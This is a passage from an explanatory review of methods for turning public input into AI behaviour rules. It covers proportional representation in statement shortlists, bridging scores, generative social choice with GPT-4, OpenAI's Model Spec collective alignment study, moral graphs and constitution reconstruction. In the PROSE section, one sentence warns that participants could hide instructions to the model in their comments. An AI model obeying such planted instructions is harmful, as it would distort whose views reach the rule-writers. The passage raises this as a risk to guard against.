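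People who explored the map trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and reported a better understanding of how it was made. They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it, though this result is less certain (0.34, p = 0.06). Their support for the policies did not change detectably. One participant said that knowing people's backgrounds explained their opinions, "but I still disagree". People in the minority can therefore become more willing to accept a result (losers' consent) without changing their position.

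The interview made people feel more heard by 0.51 standard deviations. But among people who had been interviewed, the map raised trust by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and reacted more strongly when the decision went against them. Asking for detailed input may raise expectations that a consultation can't meet.

The decisions had no real consequences, so the experiment may overstate how readily people would accept a rule that affected them. It also relied on deception. For the people who saw the map, the researchers selected the other participants so that their average support would match the predetermined result. Trust still rose, so organisers can't use participants' trust as proof that a process was fair.

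## How minority opinions enter or drop out of a short list

A consultation may collect hundreds of statements and report only five or ten. The rule for choosing them determines whether readers learn that a minority exists, so people can lose out before anyone makes a decision.

Suppose 100 people vote on ten statements and the organisers can shortlist five. Sixty people approve only statements a1 to a5, and the other 40 approve only b1 to b5.

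| Rule | Resulting list | Places for the 60 | Places for the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count approvals | a1 to a5 | 5 | 0 |
| Share places in proportion | Three a's and two b's | 3 | 2 |
| Require support from both groups | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Each a has 60 approvals and each b has 40, so a simple count gives the minority nothing. It would still get nothing with 49 supporters. A rule that requires support from both groups rejects all ten statements, because nobody approves anything from the other side. The empty list correctly reports that there is no common ground, but it tells readers nothing about what people think. (Polis's group-aware consensus never gives a score of exactly zero. If the organisers used it to fill the five places anyway, the a's would win by 0.023 to 0.016, purely because of the smoothing term.)

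### Justified representation

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of statements as a committee election, in which the statements are the candidates and an agree vote counts as approval. Theorists of committee elections have worked out what representation a large enough minority is entitled to.

With n people and k places, each place corresponds to n/k people, here 100/5 = 20. A list provides justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement, at least one person approves something on the list. The list of five a's fails because the 40 are more than 20 and all approve b1, but none of them approves any a.

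The condition is weak, since four a's and one b would satisfy it, and so would one a and four b's. Extended justified representation entitles larger groups to more places. If at least ℓ × n/k people share at least ℓ approved statements, at least one of them must approve ℓ or more statements on the list. The 60 can therefore claim three places and the 40 can claim two, which fills the list.

Proportional approval voting always meets this stricter condition. A list earns one point from each person for the first statement on it that they approve, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The list with the most points wins.

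| List | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five a's | 137 | 0 | 137 |
| Four a's, one b | 125 | 40 | 165 |
| Three a's, two b's | 110 | 60 | **170** |
| Two a's, three b's | 90 | 73.3 | 163.3 |

A fourth statement of type a would add 60/4 = 15 points, while a second of type b would add 40/2 = 20. Each extra statement for the same people counts for less, so a minority statement is eventually added to the list.

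A minority can still drop out if it is too small or splits its votes. A group of 15 people has no claim to one of five places, though it would have a claim to one of ten. If 40 people share an opinion but each quarter of them approves a different wording, no statement has more than ten supporters and the group loses its claim. Moderators can prevent this by merging similar statements before the vote.

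Bland statements can also satisfy a minority's claim to representation. If all 100 people approve "a chatbot should be honest", that statement and four a's together provide justified representation, although the list includes nothing that the 40 distinctively want. Five such platitudes would satisfy even the extended condition. In Collective Constitutional AI, nearly everyone could agree with some principle on the list, so justified representation would probably have done little to keep the contested statements that the consensus score removed.

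### When each person votes on only a few statements

These rules assume that every participant votes on every statement, but in vTaiwan's Uber consultation the average participant voted on about 5% of them. Halpern and colleagues asked what organisers can still guarantee when so many votes are missing.

Approval totals alone do not show whether a short list leaves some participants unrepresented. Suppose the list has two places, half the participants approve only statement 1, and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% support, but a list of 2 and 3 contains nothing the first half approves. Organisers can detect this only if some participants voted on at least two of the three statements. With hundreds of statements, few participants will happen to vote on any particular pair.

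If the organisers decide in advance which statements each person will see, the number of participants they need grows at least with the square of the number of statements, even for a short list of two. For some longer short lists, the number grows at least with the eleventh power, so twice as many statements would require about 2,000 times as many participants.

The alternative is an adaptive algorithm. The one Halpern and colleagues propose starts with an arbitrary list. It shows each new participant the current list plus some other statements, and uses the answers to estimate whether a swap would raise the proportional score. If so, it makes the swap, then repeats the process. The number of participants needed then grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, but early voters influence what later ones see.

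The worst-case guarantee is still impractical. For a short list with five places, 100 statements, 20 votes per person and 95% confidence, the formula shows that it could require up to about 2.2 billion participants. The case for the method therefore depends on how well it performs with real data.

Halpern and colleagues tested the algorithm on 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 voters each, choosing lists of five, seven and ten statements. They removed statements that more than 60% of people approved, since these make representation too easy, and showed each simulated voter 20 statements. An improved version of the algorithm, which shows promising statements more often and reuses old votes, produced lists that passed a test for extended justified representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the statements with the most approvals passed in 62% of cases, even with everyone's votes on every statement.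 Passing the test guarantees this kind of representation, but failing doesn't rule it out, so the true rates may be higher. However, Polis participants had left most votes blank, so the researchers had to predict the missing ones to run the simulation.

Simply counting approvals did worse on a dataset that combined two Reddit forums, one mainly for American conservatives. It chose ten of the 2,135 comments. About 60% of voters approved at least seven of the ten, but about 25% approved one or none. With a proportional method, fewer than 10% approved so few. Counting approvals may therefore be adequate when opinions overlap, but it fails when they divide into camps.

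To use the adaptive method, an organiser has to control which statements people see. Polis's own routing favours popular statements, which serves a different purpose. The guarantee also doesn't cover statements that arrive late unless enough people vote on them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions.

### Bridging rules

Bridging rules look for statements that people on different sides support. The simplest one scores a statement by its approval in the least supportive group:

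Score = lowest share of approval in any group

If support is equal in every group, this score doesn't depend on the number of groups, as Polis's product does.

The minimum and the product both correspond to members of a family called power means. For approval shares s₁ to s_g in g groups, the general formula is:

Score = ((s₁^p + … + s_g^p) / g)^(1/p)

The organiser's choice of p determines how much the least supportive group affects a statement's score. As p falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches that group's level of support. As p approaches 0, the score approaches the geometric mean of the groups' support levels, which ranks statements in the same order as their product. At p = 1, the score is the ordinary average of those levels.

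| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Minimum | Geometric mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 55% | 0.55 | **0.72** | **0.75** |
| Q | 60% | 60% | **0.60** | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The minimum selects Q, and the other two select P. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) also mentions a smoothed version of the minimum, which Konya and colleagues used in their collective dialogues.

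All these rules can leave most people out. Suppose the running example also has five mild statements, c1 to c5, and the same 20 moderates approve all of them (12 of the 60 and eight of the 40). Each c has 20% support in both groups, while every a and b has no support in one of them. A bridging rule that ranks statements by their minimum support across the groups fills the list with c's. This displaces both of the main opinions and leaves 80 people with nothing on the list that they approve.

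As with Polis, the choice of groups also matters, because a rule that favours opinions shared by left and right does not help a minority set apart by something other than left-right politics.

### The cost of guaranteeing a place

Organisers don't have to choose between a bridging score and representation. Revel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, propose taking the highest-scoring list that also provides justified representation. They measure the cost as:

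Cost ratio = best total score without the requirement / total score with it

In the original example, five a's collect 300 approvals, which is 1.07 times the 280 collected by four a's and one b. Three a's and two b's would collect 260, raising the ratio to 1.15, but justified representation doesn't require a second b.

With eight places and the minimum as the score, the loss can be severe, with a ratio as high as 8. But if people fall into two groups, each with at least one statement that all its members approve, the organisers can represent everyone with two places and fill the other six as they like. The ratio is then at most 8/6, or about 1.33.

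Revel and colleagues studied real opinions using comments from Remesh, a platform where participants answer questions in their own words and vote on each other's answers. About 300 Americans took part in each of two sessions on campus protests and the right to assemble. For each of ten questions, the researchers selected eight comments using three different scores.

| Score | Already met the condition | People with nothing on the list, before and after | Cost ratio |
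|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 30% of questions | 18%, 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 50% of questions | 15%, 4% | 1.06 |
| Software rating of the text | 100% of questions | 4%, 2% | 1.18 |

The software, Google's Perspective API, rates qualities such as compassion, reasoning and respect without using any votes. It still represented more people than the rule designed to bridge political groups. Revel and colleagues suggest that these qualities may appeal to a broader range of people than the three political groups capture.

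Participants each voted on only a few comments, and Remesh predicted the rest of their votes. Those predictions and the software may appear to agree only because both favour long comments. The same predictions determine who counts as represented in every row of the table. The researchers also only reordered old comments, so they couldn't observe how people would react to the new lists.

The improvement for approval counts and bridging is large enough to be useful, with only a small loss in score. Meeting the condition took no more than two comments per question. The method also needs no information about anyone's politics or background, because it finds groups from the votes.

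### Balance, variety and consensus

Because so few comments can meet the condition, the majority can take the rest of the list. A common procedure keeps adding the statement approved by the largest number of unrepresented people until no statement is approved by at least n/k of them. It then fills the remaining places by score. In the running example, if the score is the number of approvals, it picks an a, then a b, then three more a's, so the 60 people get four places and the 40 get one.

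Fish, Gölz and colleagues therefore proposed balanced justified representation in *Generative Social Choice* (2023). A list passes if the organisers can assign participants to its statements in equal numbers, 20 to each in this example, without leaving any group of 20 or more who all approve the same statement but are all assigned to statements they don't approve. A list of four a's and one b fails because only 20 of the 40 b supporters can be assigned to the b, and the other 20 have to go to a's although they all approve b2. A list of three a's and two b's passes.

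In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (February 2026) compared these approaches on the same Remesh data. They tested approximate procedures for plain and balanced justified representation, and their own version that also avoids selecting similar opinions. They compared these with counting approvals, bridging, maximising variety and choosing at random. The main results come from two controversial questions, on which more than 20% of participants approved of none of the five opinions chosen at random.

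For lists of two or three opinions, the researchers' own method typically left the fewest people unrepresented. Choosing the opinions with the most approvals did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. Bridging did better than counting approvals but usually worse than the methods designed for representation. On somewhat longer lists, the method that maximises variety could do better than both plain and balanced justified representation.

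No method was best at everything. Besides representation, Hafid and colleagues measured how well each list covered the range of opinions. They took the omitted opinion least like anything on the list and calculated the share of participants who had voted differently on it and on the listed opinion closest to it. The variety method did best on this measure and counting approvals did worst, as one would expect. Bridging was best at finding a single opinion that every political group supported. The representation methods were about as good at this as counting approvals, so including minority opinions did not remove those with broad support.

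Their measure of repetition is harder to interpret. It treats two opinions as near-copies if participants' votes on them differ by no more than a threshold, printed as 0.8. Taken literally, this would include opinions on which 80% of people voted differently, so the figure is either a misprint or a very loose standard.

The general pattern also appeared in data from an online citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom, where the votes were complete, so Remesh's predictions are less likely to have produced the result. But two controversial questions provide little evidence for ranking the methods, and Hafid and colleagues designed one of the methods compared. The findings support using a representation rule for very short lists on divisive topics. On the consensual questions, the choice of method affected representation less, because most opinions already had wide approval.

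### Writing new statements for each group

All these methods choose among statements that someone has already written. Perhaps 20 people share a concern but nobody has put it in words that all 20 would approve. Fish and colleagues use a language model to write the missing statement. Their process, generative social choice, works as follows for 100 people and five places:

1. Participants describe their views in their own words and rate a few example statements.
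2. The language model drafts candidate statements for various sets of participants.
3. The model predicts how each participant would rate each candidate.
4. The process ranks the predicted ratings for each candidate and looks at the 20th highest. It selects the candidate for which this rating is highest, so that 20 people like the statement as much as possible.
5. It sets aside the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, who now have their statement, and repeats steps 2 to 4 with everyone else until it has five statements.

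If the model predicted and drafted perfectly, the list would always provide balanced justified representation. Suppose 20 people would all give some possible statement the top rating. When the process first sets aside one of them, all 20 are still in the pool, so it could have chosen that statement. The statement it chose must therefore have the top rating from all 20 of its own supporters, including the person set aside. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not just those participants submitted.

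Fish and colleagues tried this in November 2023 with a survey on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. OpenAI funded it through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. The 100 US residents read background information, considered three scenarios, answered four open questions and rated six example statements. The five resulting statements said that the most important rule was to:

- give users control over personalisation and the data they supply
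- let users choose whether the chatbot remembers their data
- put privacy and data security first
- avoid false or misleading information
- emphasise privacy and require consent for data collection

Another 100 people then rated the five statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest total rating. Of the 100, 75 said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". Nobody had rated another statement more highly than the one they were assigned.

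Four of the five statements concern privacy or user control because the process is proportional and 72 of the original participants had raised at least one of these themes. The repetition is informative for readers who want to know how widespread a concern is, but may seem wasteful to those looking for new ideas. Truthfulness got one place, although 48 people had mentioned it, because many of them had also mentioned privacy or control and the process counts each person only once.

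The 93% figure is impressive but should be interpreted cautiously, because the statements are general and easy to endorse, like many of the principles in Collective Constitutional AI. It also reflects only each person's favourite of the five statements. The researchers didn't show the second sample a list made by another method, so the survey can't measure how much the process improved on a simpler one. And endorsing "user control" doesn't settle whether a chatbot should remember a user's illness by default.

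### Dependence on predicted ratings

The original 100 participants never rated the final statements. The model predicted their ratings, and those predictions decided which statement won and whom the process set aside. To check the predictions, Fish and colleagues hid one example rating at a time and had GPT-4 predict it from the person's other answers. Across 600 such tests, GPT-4's prediction was usually within one step on a five-step scale, but it tended to avoid the extremes. The process uses only the order of the ratings, so a uniform pull towards the middle does no harm. But if the model underestimated support for some kinds of opinion more than for others, people who hold those opinions might never receive a suitable statement.

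When drafting for a large, mixed group, GPT-4 also tended to write bland statements meant to please everyone. It did better when the researchers first found people with similar views and had it write for them. Four of the five final statements came from such small groups. A minority's place on the list may therefore depend on the software identifying it as a group before drafting, much as it does in Polis.

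In a second paper called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how errors affect the guarantee. Their system, PROSE, replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, the nine get nine tenths of the words. PROSE first looks for statements with enough supporters for their length, counting only people who would give the statement the highest rating. It then gradually lowers the rating required.

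The guarantee weakens steadily as errors grow. If predicted ratings can be wrong by one level in either direction, a group may get statements two levels worse than the one it could have claimed. If the model finds statements with only half the support of the best possible ones, a group must be twice as large to be guaranteed a place on the list. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other process could offer a stronger guarantee under the same rating errors.

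PROSE was tested on three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its lists averaged 3.39 to 3.87 on a six-level scale, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four simpler methods. However, the scores came from GPT-4o, which also ran PROSE, and not from the people who wrote the texts.

Boehmer and colleagues tried to keep the test independent by having the evaluator predict ratings with a different procedure from PROSE's. Their predictions correlated only weakly, which reduces the risk that the evaluator was just repeating PROSE's predictions but also means that at least one of the procedures predicts people's ratings poorly. On reviews of an obesity drug, a list that GPT-4o wrote without reading any reviews scored 3.15 against 3.39 for PROSE, a difference that could be due to chance. The evaluator may be giving high scores to plausible opinions about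 a drug as well as to those that reflect the reviews.

Boehmer and colleagues warn that a language model may favour some viewpoints, and that participants could hide instructions to the model in their comments. They say such lists should at most inform political decisions. An organiser could rely less on predictions by asking the original participants to rate the finished statements and checking which of them gave low ratings.

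### Who counts towards the quota

Whether an opinion earns a place on the short list depends on who took part. Suppose 40% of the public hold opinion b, but only 15 of the 100 volunteers do. A group needs 20 volunteers to claim one of the five places, so even a perfectly proportional rule can leave opinion b out.

Sortition, the selection of a panel by lottery, addresses the under-representation of a minority before the vote. Organisers usually draw from a pool of volunteers and set quotas so that the panel resembles the public in age, region and similar traits. Weighting addresses the problem after the vote. For example, a minority might make up 40% of the public but only 15 of 100 participants. If each of the 15 counts as 40/15 = 2.67 people and each of the other 85 as 60/85 = 0.71, the minority regains 40% of the weight and a claim to two places on the short list.

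Organisers rarely know the true split of opinion in advance, so they have to weight by recorded traits. This helps a minority position only if that position is more common among the kinds of people who are missing. Weighting also makes the result less stable, since the total now moves by 2.67 if one of the 15 changes their mind.

### From a list to a default

Listing an opinion makes it visible, but a chatbot still needs one default behaviour for each situation, so it cannot follow two statements that contradict each other there. The five statements about personalisation can all influence the same chatbot, because it can protect privacy, offer control and tell the truth at once.

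Suppose 60 people want a chatbot to keep its opinions to itself and 40 want it to share them. A developer uses a proportional list of five principles as a constitution, with three for the first view and two for the second. For each pair of answers, a judging model applies one principle drawn at random. The neutral answer then wins 60% of its comparisons with the opinionated one, which makes its score ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score will always stay neutral, so the minority's two principles have no influence on its default behaviour.

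Averaging people's priorities can underrepresent a minority. Noothigattu and colleagues built their Moral Machine system by averaging the weights that voters gave to features such as age. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) considered two groups whose members all agree among themselves, and counted how often the minority gets its way under this method when the groups disagree. Even if everyone reports their priorities honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of these disagreements than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' priorities move further apart.

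In a geometric example, arrows of equal length represent each group's priorities, and the cases to be decided are spread evenly in all directions. If 60 arrows point in the majority's direction and 40 in the minority's, their average points closer to the majority's.

| Angle between the two groups' priorities | Disputes won by the 40% minority |
|---|---|
| 30° | 40% |
| 90° | 37% |
| 150° | 26% |
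| 170° | 11% |

When the majority's and minority's priorities are exactly opposed, averaging them cancels them out only in part. The result still favours the majority, and the minority wins nothing. Feffer and colleagues show that exaggeration makes this worse: if both groups misreport their priorities to get their way, there may be no stable outcome, and where there is one, the majority wins every dispute.

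One alternative is to pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences. A minority of 40 people in a group of 100 would then win 40% of disputes on average, but a chatbot that worked this way might treat two users differently for no reason that either could see. When a choice affects only one user, letting each user have their own setting avoids the need for random selection. Separate settings don't help with a question such as whether a chatbot should report suspected crimes, because the answer also affects other people.

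Organisers can also ask for consent to a default instead of support for a statement. Approving b1 doesn't show whether someone merely prefers it to a1 or would find a1 intolerable. A ballot could list complete default behaviours and ask of each, "Could you accept this, even if it isn't your first choice?" In the invented example at the start, answer B was nobody's favourite, but everyone rated it 5 or more and might have consented to it.

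If the organisers require consent from both groups, a minority gains a veto. If no option wins enough consent, the chatbot keeps doing what its developer had already chosen, so whichever group prefers that behaviour has a reason to reject every alternative.

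## Turning reasons and interviews into written rules

Even a default that everyone accepts has to be turned into a written rule. People can recognise answer B in a list of three, but a model needs a rule it can apply to questions nobody voted on. Whoever writes the rule has to merge opinions that look alike, reword them, and leave out what doesn't fit.

The reasons behind a vote affect which other cases its result should apply to. Suppose 30 people choose B, the answer that sets out both sides of a political question. Twelve don't trust a chatbot's judgment, ten don't want a company to influence voters, and eight want to make up their own minds. All 30 would support the rule "set out the main arguments on each side". But if a user then says they have read both sides and asks what the chatbot thinks, the eight might be happy for it to answer, while the ten would still object. Whoever writes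 the rule has to decide whether the chatbot should answer, because the votes for B don't settle it.

### OpenAI's study of its own rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution, a long public document with rules for its models and examples of how to apply them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes an attempt to revise it with the help of the roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries whose ratings became the CoVal dataset. About a third lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English but could write in their native language.

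Each participant ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover different realistic views and had used its model GPT-4o to generate the fourth.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, the researchers built the Model Spec Ranker, a language model instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the Ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on prompts about expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in prompts involving political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

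### What 80% agreement measures

Four answers form six pairs. If agreement means the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, a random ranking would score 50% on average. Someone who swaps the Ranker's first and second choices would still agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. An average of 80% could therefore occur even if most participants preferred a different answer from the Ranker's first choice. It could also occur if they disagreed with the Ranker only about which of two bad answers was worse. The first case is a much bigger problem for a developer, because a chatbot gives only one answer.

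Some of the missing 20% may reflect disagreement among participants, since no single ranking can match conflicting judgments. A developer would need to know how well the best possible ranking could do before concluding that the Spec failed on a fifth of the comparisons.

The Ranker might also agree with people for reasons that have little to do with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the underlying model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec, or with a deliberately different one, would help show how much of the agreement depends on what the Spec says.

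Even a score of 100% would not have shown that participants approved of the Spec. They might like the answers it favours and still reject its reasons, or object to how much authority it gives OpenAI. They also judged each case in isolation. OpenAI gives the example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. Nobody asked participants whether the changes OpenAI eventually proposed were what they had meant.

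### From disagreements to proposed changes

The researchers tried two ways of turning the largest gaps into changes to the Spec. In the automated process, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and in people's explanations, then proposed new wording. The Ranker re-ranked the answers under the new wording, and the process selected proposals that improved agreement with the participants.

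This test is partly circular because it favours any wording that moves the Ranker closer to the participants, even if another model or a human reader would understand it differently. OpenAI notes that the results can change with the model used. The test also does little to reward proposals that reflect a minority view, since the easiest way to raise average agreement is to follow the more common ranking. The study deliberately focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements between participants to future research.

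In the other process, a researcher reviewed the participants' preferences as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then classified each written explanation as supporting the change, contradicting it or not addressing it. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated process missed. But reading explanations this closely takes time, so the method wouldn't work well with many more participants.

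Checking proposed changes against people's explanations doesn't settle how to count explanations that don't mention the change. Suppose 60 of 1,000 explanations support a change, 20 contradict it and 920 don't address it. Support is 75% among the explanations that address the change and 6% among all of them, but we can't tell from either figure what the other 920 people think. OpenAI acknowledges that finding out requires going back and asking people directly about the change and its effects on the model.

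### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and rejected

OpenAI separated clarifications from changes of principle. A clarification was needed when what participants wanted already fitted the Spec's principles but the wording left room for doubt. The more authority a rule had, the less likely OpenAI was to change it. In the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), nobody can override root-level rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can override system-level ones. Below these are defaults that developers or users can change.

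OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of the study, gives an example of each outcome. The October Spec is consistent with all three.

| Proposal | Outcome | Position in the October 2025 Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify that the chatbot may write political content for a broad audience | Adopted | Allowed whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Banned by a root-level rule |
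| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Restricted by a system-level rule |

The adopted change was modest. According to OwnYourAI, the earlier text already allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text refers to content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that the subject makes no difference. The chatbot may write a persuasive speech for an election candidate, for example, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In these three examples, the public's views helped clarify existing policy without overturning it.

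OpenAI had a serious argument against tailored political content: anyone could get material for manipulating a person by pretending to be that person. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for a certain candidate and asks the chatbot to change his mind. The chatbot should give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but not arguments designed for him.

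A participant who sees only the father's request has little reason to think of this. The harm appears when many people can make such requests, much as unequal treatment of two political parties appears only when someone compares several answers. OpenAI says its study wasn't designed to account for such wider effects. The company could have explained the argument to participants and asked them to judge the request again, to see whether they still disagreed with the ban once they knew the reason.

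The erotica proposal also had support elsewhere. According to commentary in the Model Spec, many users and developers had wanted a "grown-up mode" since the first version came out in May 2024, and OpenAI was exploring how to provide one. OwnYourAI attributes the delay to the need for more research and safeguards. So participants and OpenAI may have agreed on the aim and differed only on when it would be safe to act.

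All of these decisions went through internal review, where reviewers weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and doubts about whether the model could reliably judge a user's intent. The research team rewrote proposals by hand during the discussions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the normal procedure, in which any employee can propose a change and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one source of changes, alongside internal problems, new policies and new products. Participants in the 2025 study were therefore advisers, and they never saw the several interpretations that shaped the reviewed text.

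### Asking which value is wiser

OpenAI worked backwards from judgments about finished answers. Klingefjord and colleagues (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose starting with interviews about what people value. They distinguish values from preferences, goals and norms, and record each value on a "values card". Participants then consider two cards for the same situation and say which is wiser. The result is a moral graph, a collection of entries in this form:

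(context, values card 1, values card 2), where card 2 is wiser than card 1 in that context

In a hypothetical case, a student thinking of leaving university asks a chatbot for advice. In interviews, 70 of 100 people say the chatbot should give the student facts about costs and job prospects, and 30 say it should help the student work out what they want from life. After reading cards describing both values, 55 people judge the second wiser. The moral graph would therefore favour helping the student reflect, even though a count of the original answers would favour giving facts.

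A value that few people mention can thus win if others see its merit once they read it, which is an advantage over formats that count only the opinions people arrive with. The format helps a minority much less if others understand its values and still reject them. The organisers must also decide whether 55 votes out of 100 are enough to call a value wiser, and a graph that records only the winning direction leaves out the 45 votes on the other side. With three or more cards, the judgments could form a circle, as majority preferences in an election can.

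The question participants are asked also matters, because someone may consider a value wiser than their own and still not want a chatbot to act on it. The wording of a card can make a value sound better or worse than it did in the interview, so the person who expressed it should at least confirm the text.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that AI systems trained on a moral graph would look for solutions that benefit everyone. They argue that if increasingly autonomous systems simply follow their operators' instructions, they will carry out harmful ones too, from waging wars to making addictive products. This is a reason for developers to train models on human values at all, and it doesn't depend on whether the moral graph is the best way to collect those values.

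### Principles learned from stated reasons

Interviews take effort, and developers already have large datasets of people's choices between answers. Inverse Constitutional AI derives a constitution from such a dataset. A language model proposes principles that could explain people's choices between pairs of answers, and the method keeps the principles that best predict choices across the dataset.

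Such guesses can go wrong. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely asked for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one, which named the two unfamiliar words, so a model might infer that people like detail. But the annotator explained that the other answer, which asked the user to rephrase the message in English, seemed dismissive.

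Bell and colleagues therefore developed Grounded Constitutional AI, which uses people's written reasons as well as their choices. It also uses general statements about how AI should behave, because people who comment on finished answers seldom mention problems that a well-trained model rarely shows. The reasons come from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of judgments about answers, and the general statements come from PRISM's participants, who wrote them before talking to any model. The reasons mostly concerned whether answers were direct, correct and helpful. Tone, fairness and safety came up much more often in the general statements.

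The method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or statement as one or more principles.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the most central principles in each group.
4. The software scores the summaries and keeps the best ones. It scores those from reasons by how well they predict choices, and those from general statements by how close they are to the centre of all the statements.

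Even the first step can change what people said. In a published example, one participant wanted an AI that was friendly, didn't "show me any vile or unethical responses", remembered past conversations and was always respectful. When the language model turned this into three principles, the personal wish not to see such responses became a rule that AI should never provide them, and the request for respect got no principle of its own. Many other people probably asked for respect, so little was lost, but an unusual request dropped in the same way might not appear in anyone else's statement.

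The process protects minority positions unevenly. For the general statements, the grouping step is meant to represent different sets of values in proportion, with at least about three statements in each group. But the last step favours principles near the centre, a position Bell and colleagues use as a rough substitute for consensus. A value with its own group could still be dropped at this step because it is unlike the others.

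In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one made by Inverse Constitutional AI, both for themselves and for governing AI more widely. They also found it more morally grounded, coherent and pluralistic. However, the new method adds both reasons and general statements. People may have liked the constitution because it mentions values such as privacy and fairness, whether or not it captured the reasons for anyone's choices. Comparing two constitutions made from the same choices, one with the written reasons and one without, would isolate the effect of the reasons.

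The researchers also trained a model on each constitution. The two models scored about the same on standard tests, although the one trained on the new constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. People's preference for one constitution over another is therefore weak evidence that they would notice much difference between chatbots trained on them.

Written reasons are also limited because people may not know why they prefer an answer. Someone who favours longer answers, as PRISM's participants tended to do, might sincerely say they chose an answer because it was more informative.

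### Different lists that fit the same choices

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is a mistake to present a list of principles as the public's reasons just because it reproduces most of the public's choices. The researchers applied Inverse Constitutional AI to choices between answers from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, a dataset about following instructions. They used six sets of language models and selected up to 30 principles each time.

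They also tested a refined version, which discards principles that seldom apply or predict choices badly, and rewrites borderline ones using examples of where they succeed and fail. The table shows the average percentage of choices reproduced, counting only choices that the method had not used to build the lists. Guessing would reproduce 50%.

| | Original method | Refined method |
|---|---|---|
| Choices reproduced when a language model applies the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
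| Choices reproduced by a majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Cases in which the language model and the majority vote agree | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Even the best of these results leaves about a third of the choices unexplained. Some of that is presumably noise, since people disagree with each other and are inconsistent themselves.

The more important finding is that lists with substantially different content can reproduce the choices equally well. Two lists that each match 65 out of 100 choices might both be right on as few as 30, with each right on a different 35 of the other 70. They would then disagree on those 70 despite having the same score. Even two lists that agree on every past choice can disagree on new ones. "Prefer thorough answers" and "prefer long answers" might fit the same data, but training a chatbot on the second would reward padding.

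A list also doesn't determine a verdict when its principles conflict. Suppose a constitution has principles favouring accuracy, kindness and brevity, and a user has to choose between two comments on their novel. One is more accurate, while the other is kinder and shorter. If each principle gets one vote, the kinder comment wins two to one. If the principle that has best predicted choices takes priority, and that principle is accuracy, the more accurate comment wins. A language model that reads the whole list could choose either, and its way of weighing the principles isn't written down. So even after the public has voted, a constitution needs its own rule for aggregating its principles.

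Language models interpret the same written principle somewhat differently. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, while a model agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with the system that applies it.

By this reasoning, OpenAI's 80% measures the Model Spec as GPT-5 Thinking applied it. The Spec's authority levels and worked examples resolve some conflicts that a bare list leaves open, so rankings based on it may vary less from model to model. Repeating the comparison with several models would test this. Organisers who derive a constitution from people's choices could also produce several lists that fit the choices about equally well, then ask those people which list best describes their reasons.

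### Minority views in machine summaries

Many consultations collect comments without asking people to choose between options. A language model may then summarise hundreds of these comments for the people who write the rules, who are unlikely to see any view that the summary omits.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced *DeliberationBank*, a dataset that tests how well language models summarise people's opinions. The researchers asked ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, each to a different group of 300 people in the United States. Five language models wrote 750 summaries from sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own view on a question and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including how well it represented that view.

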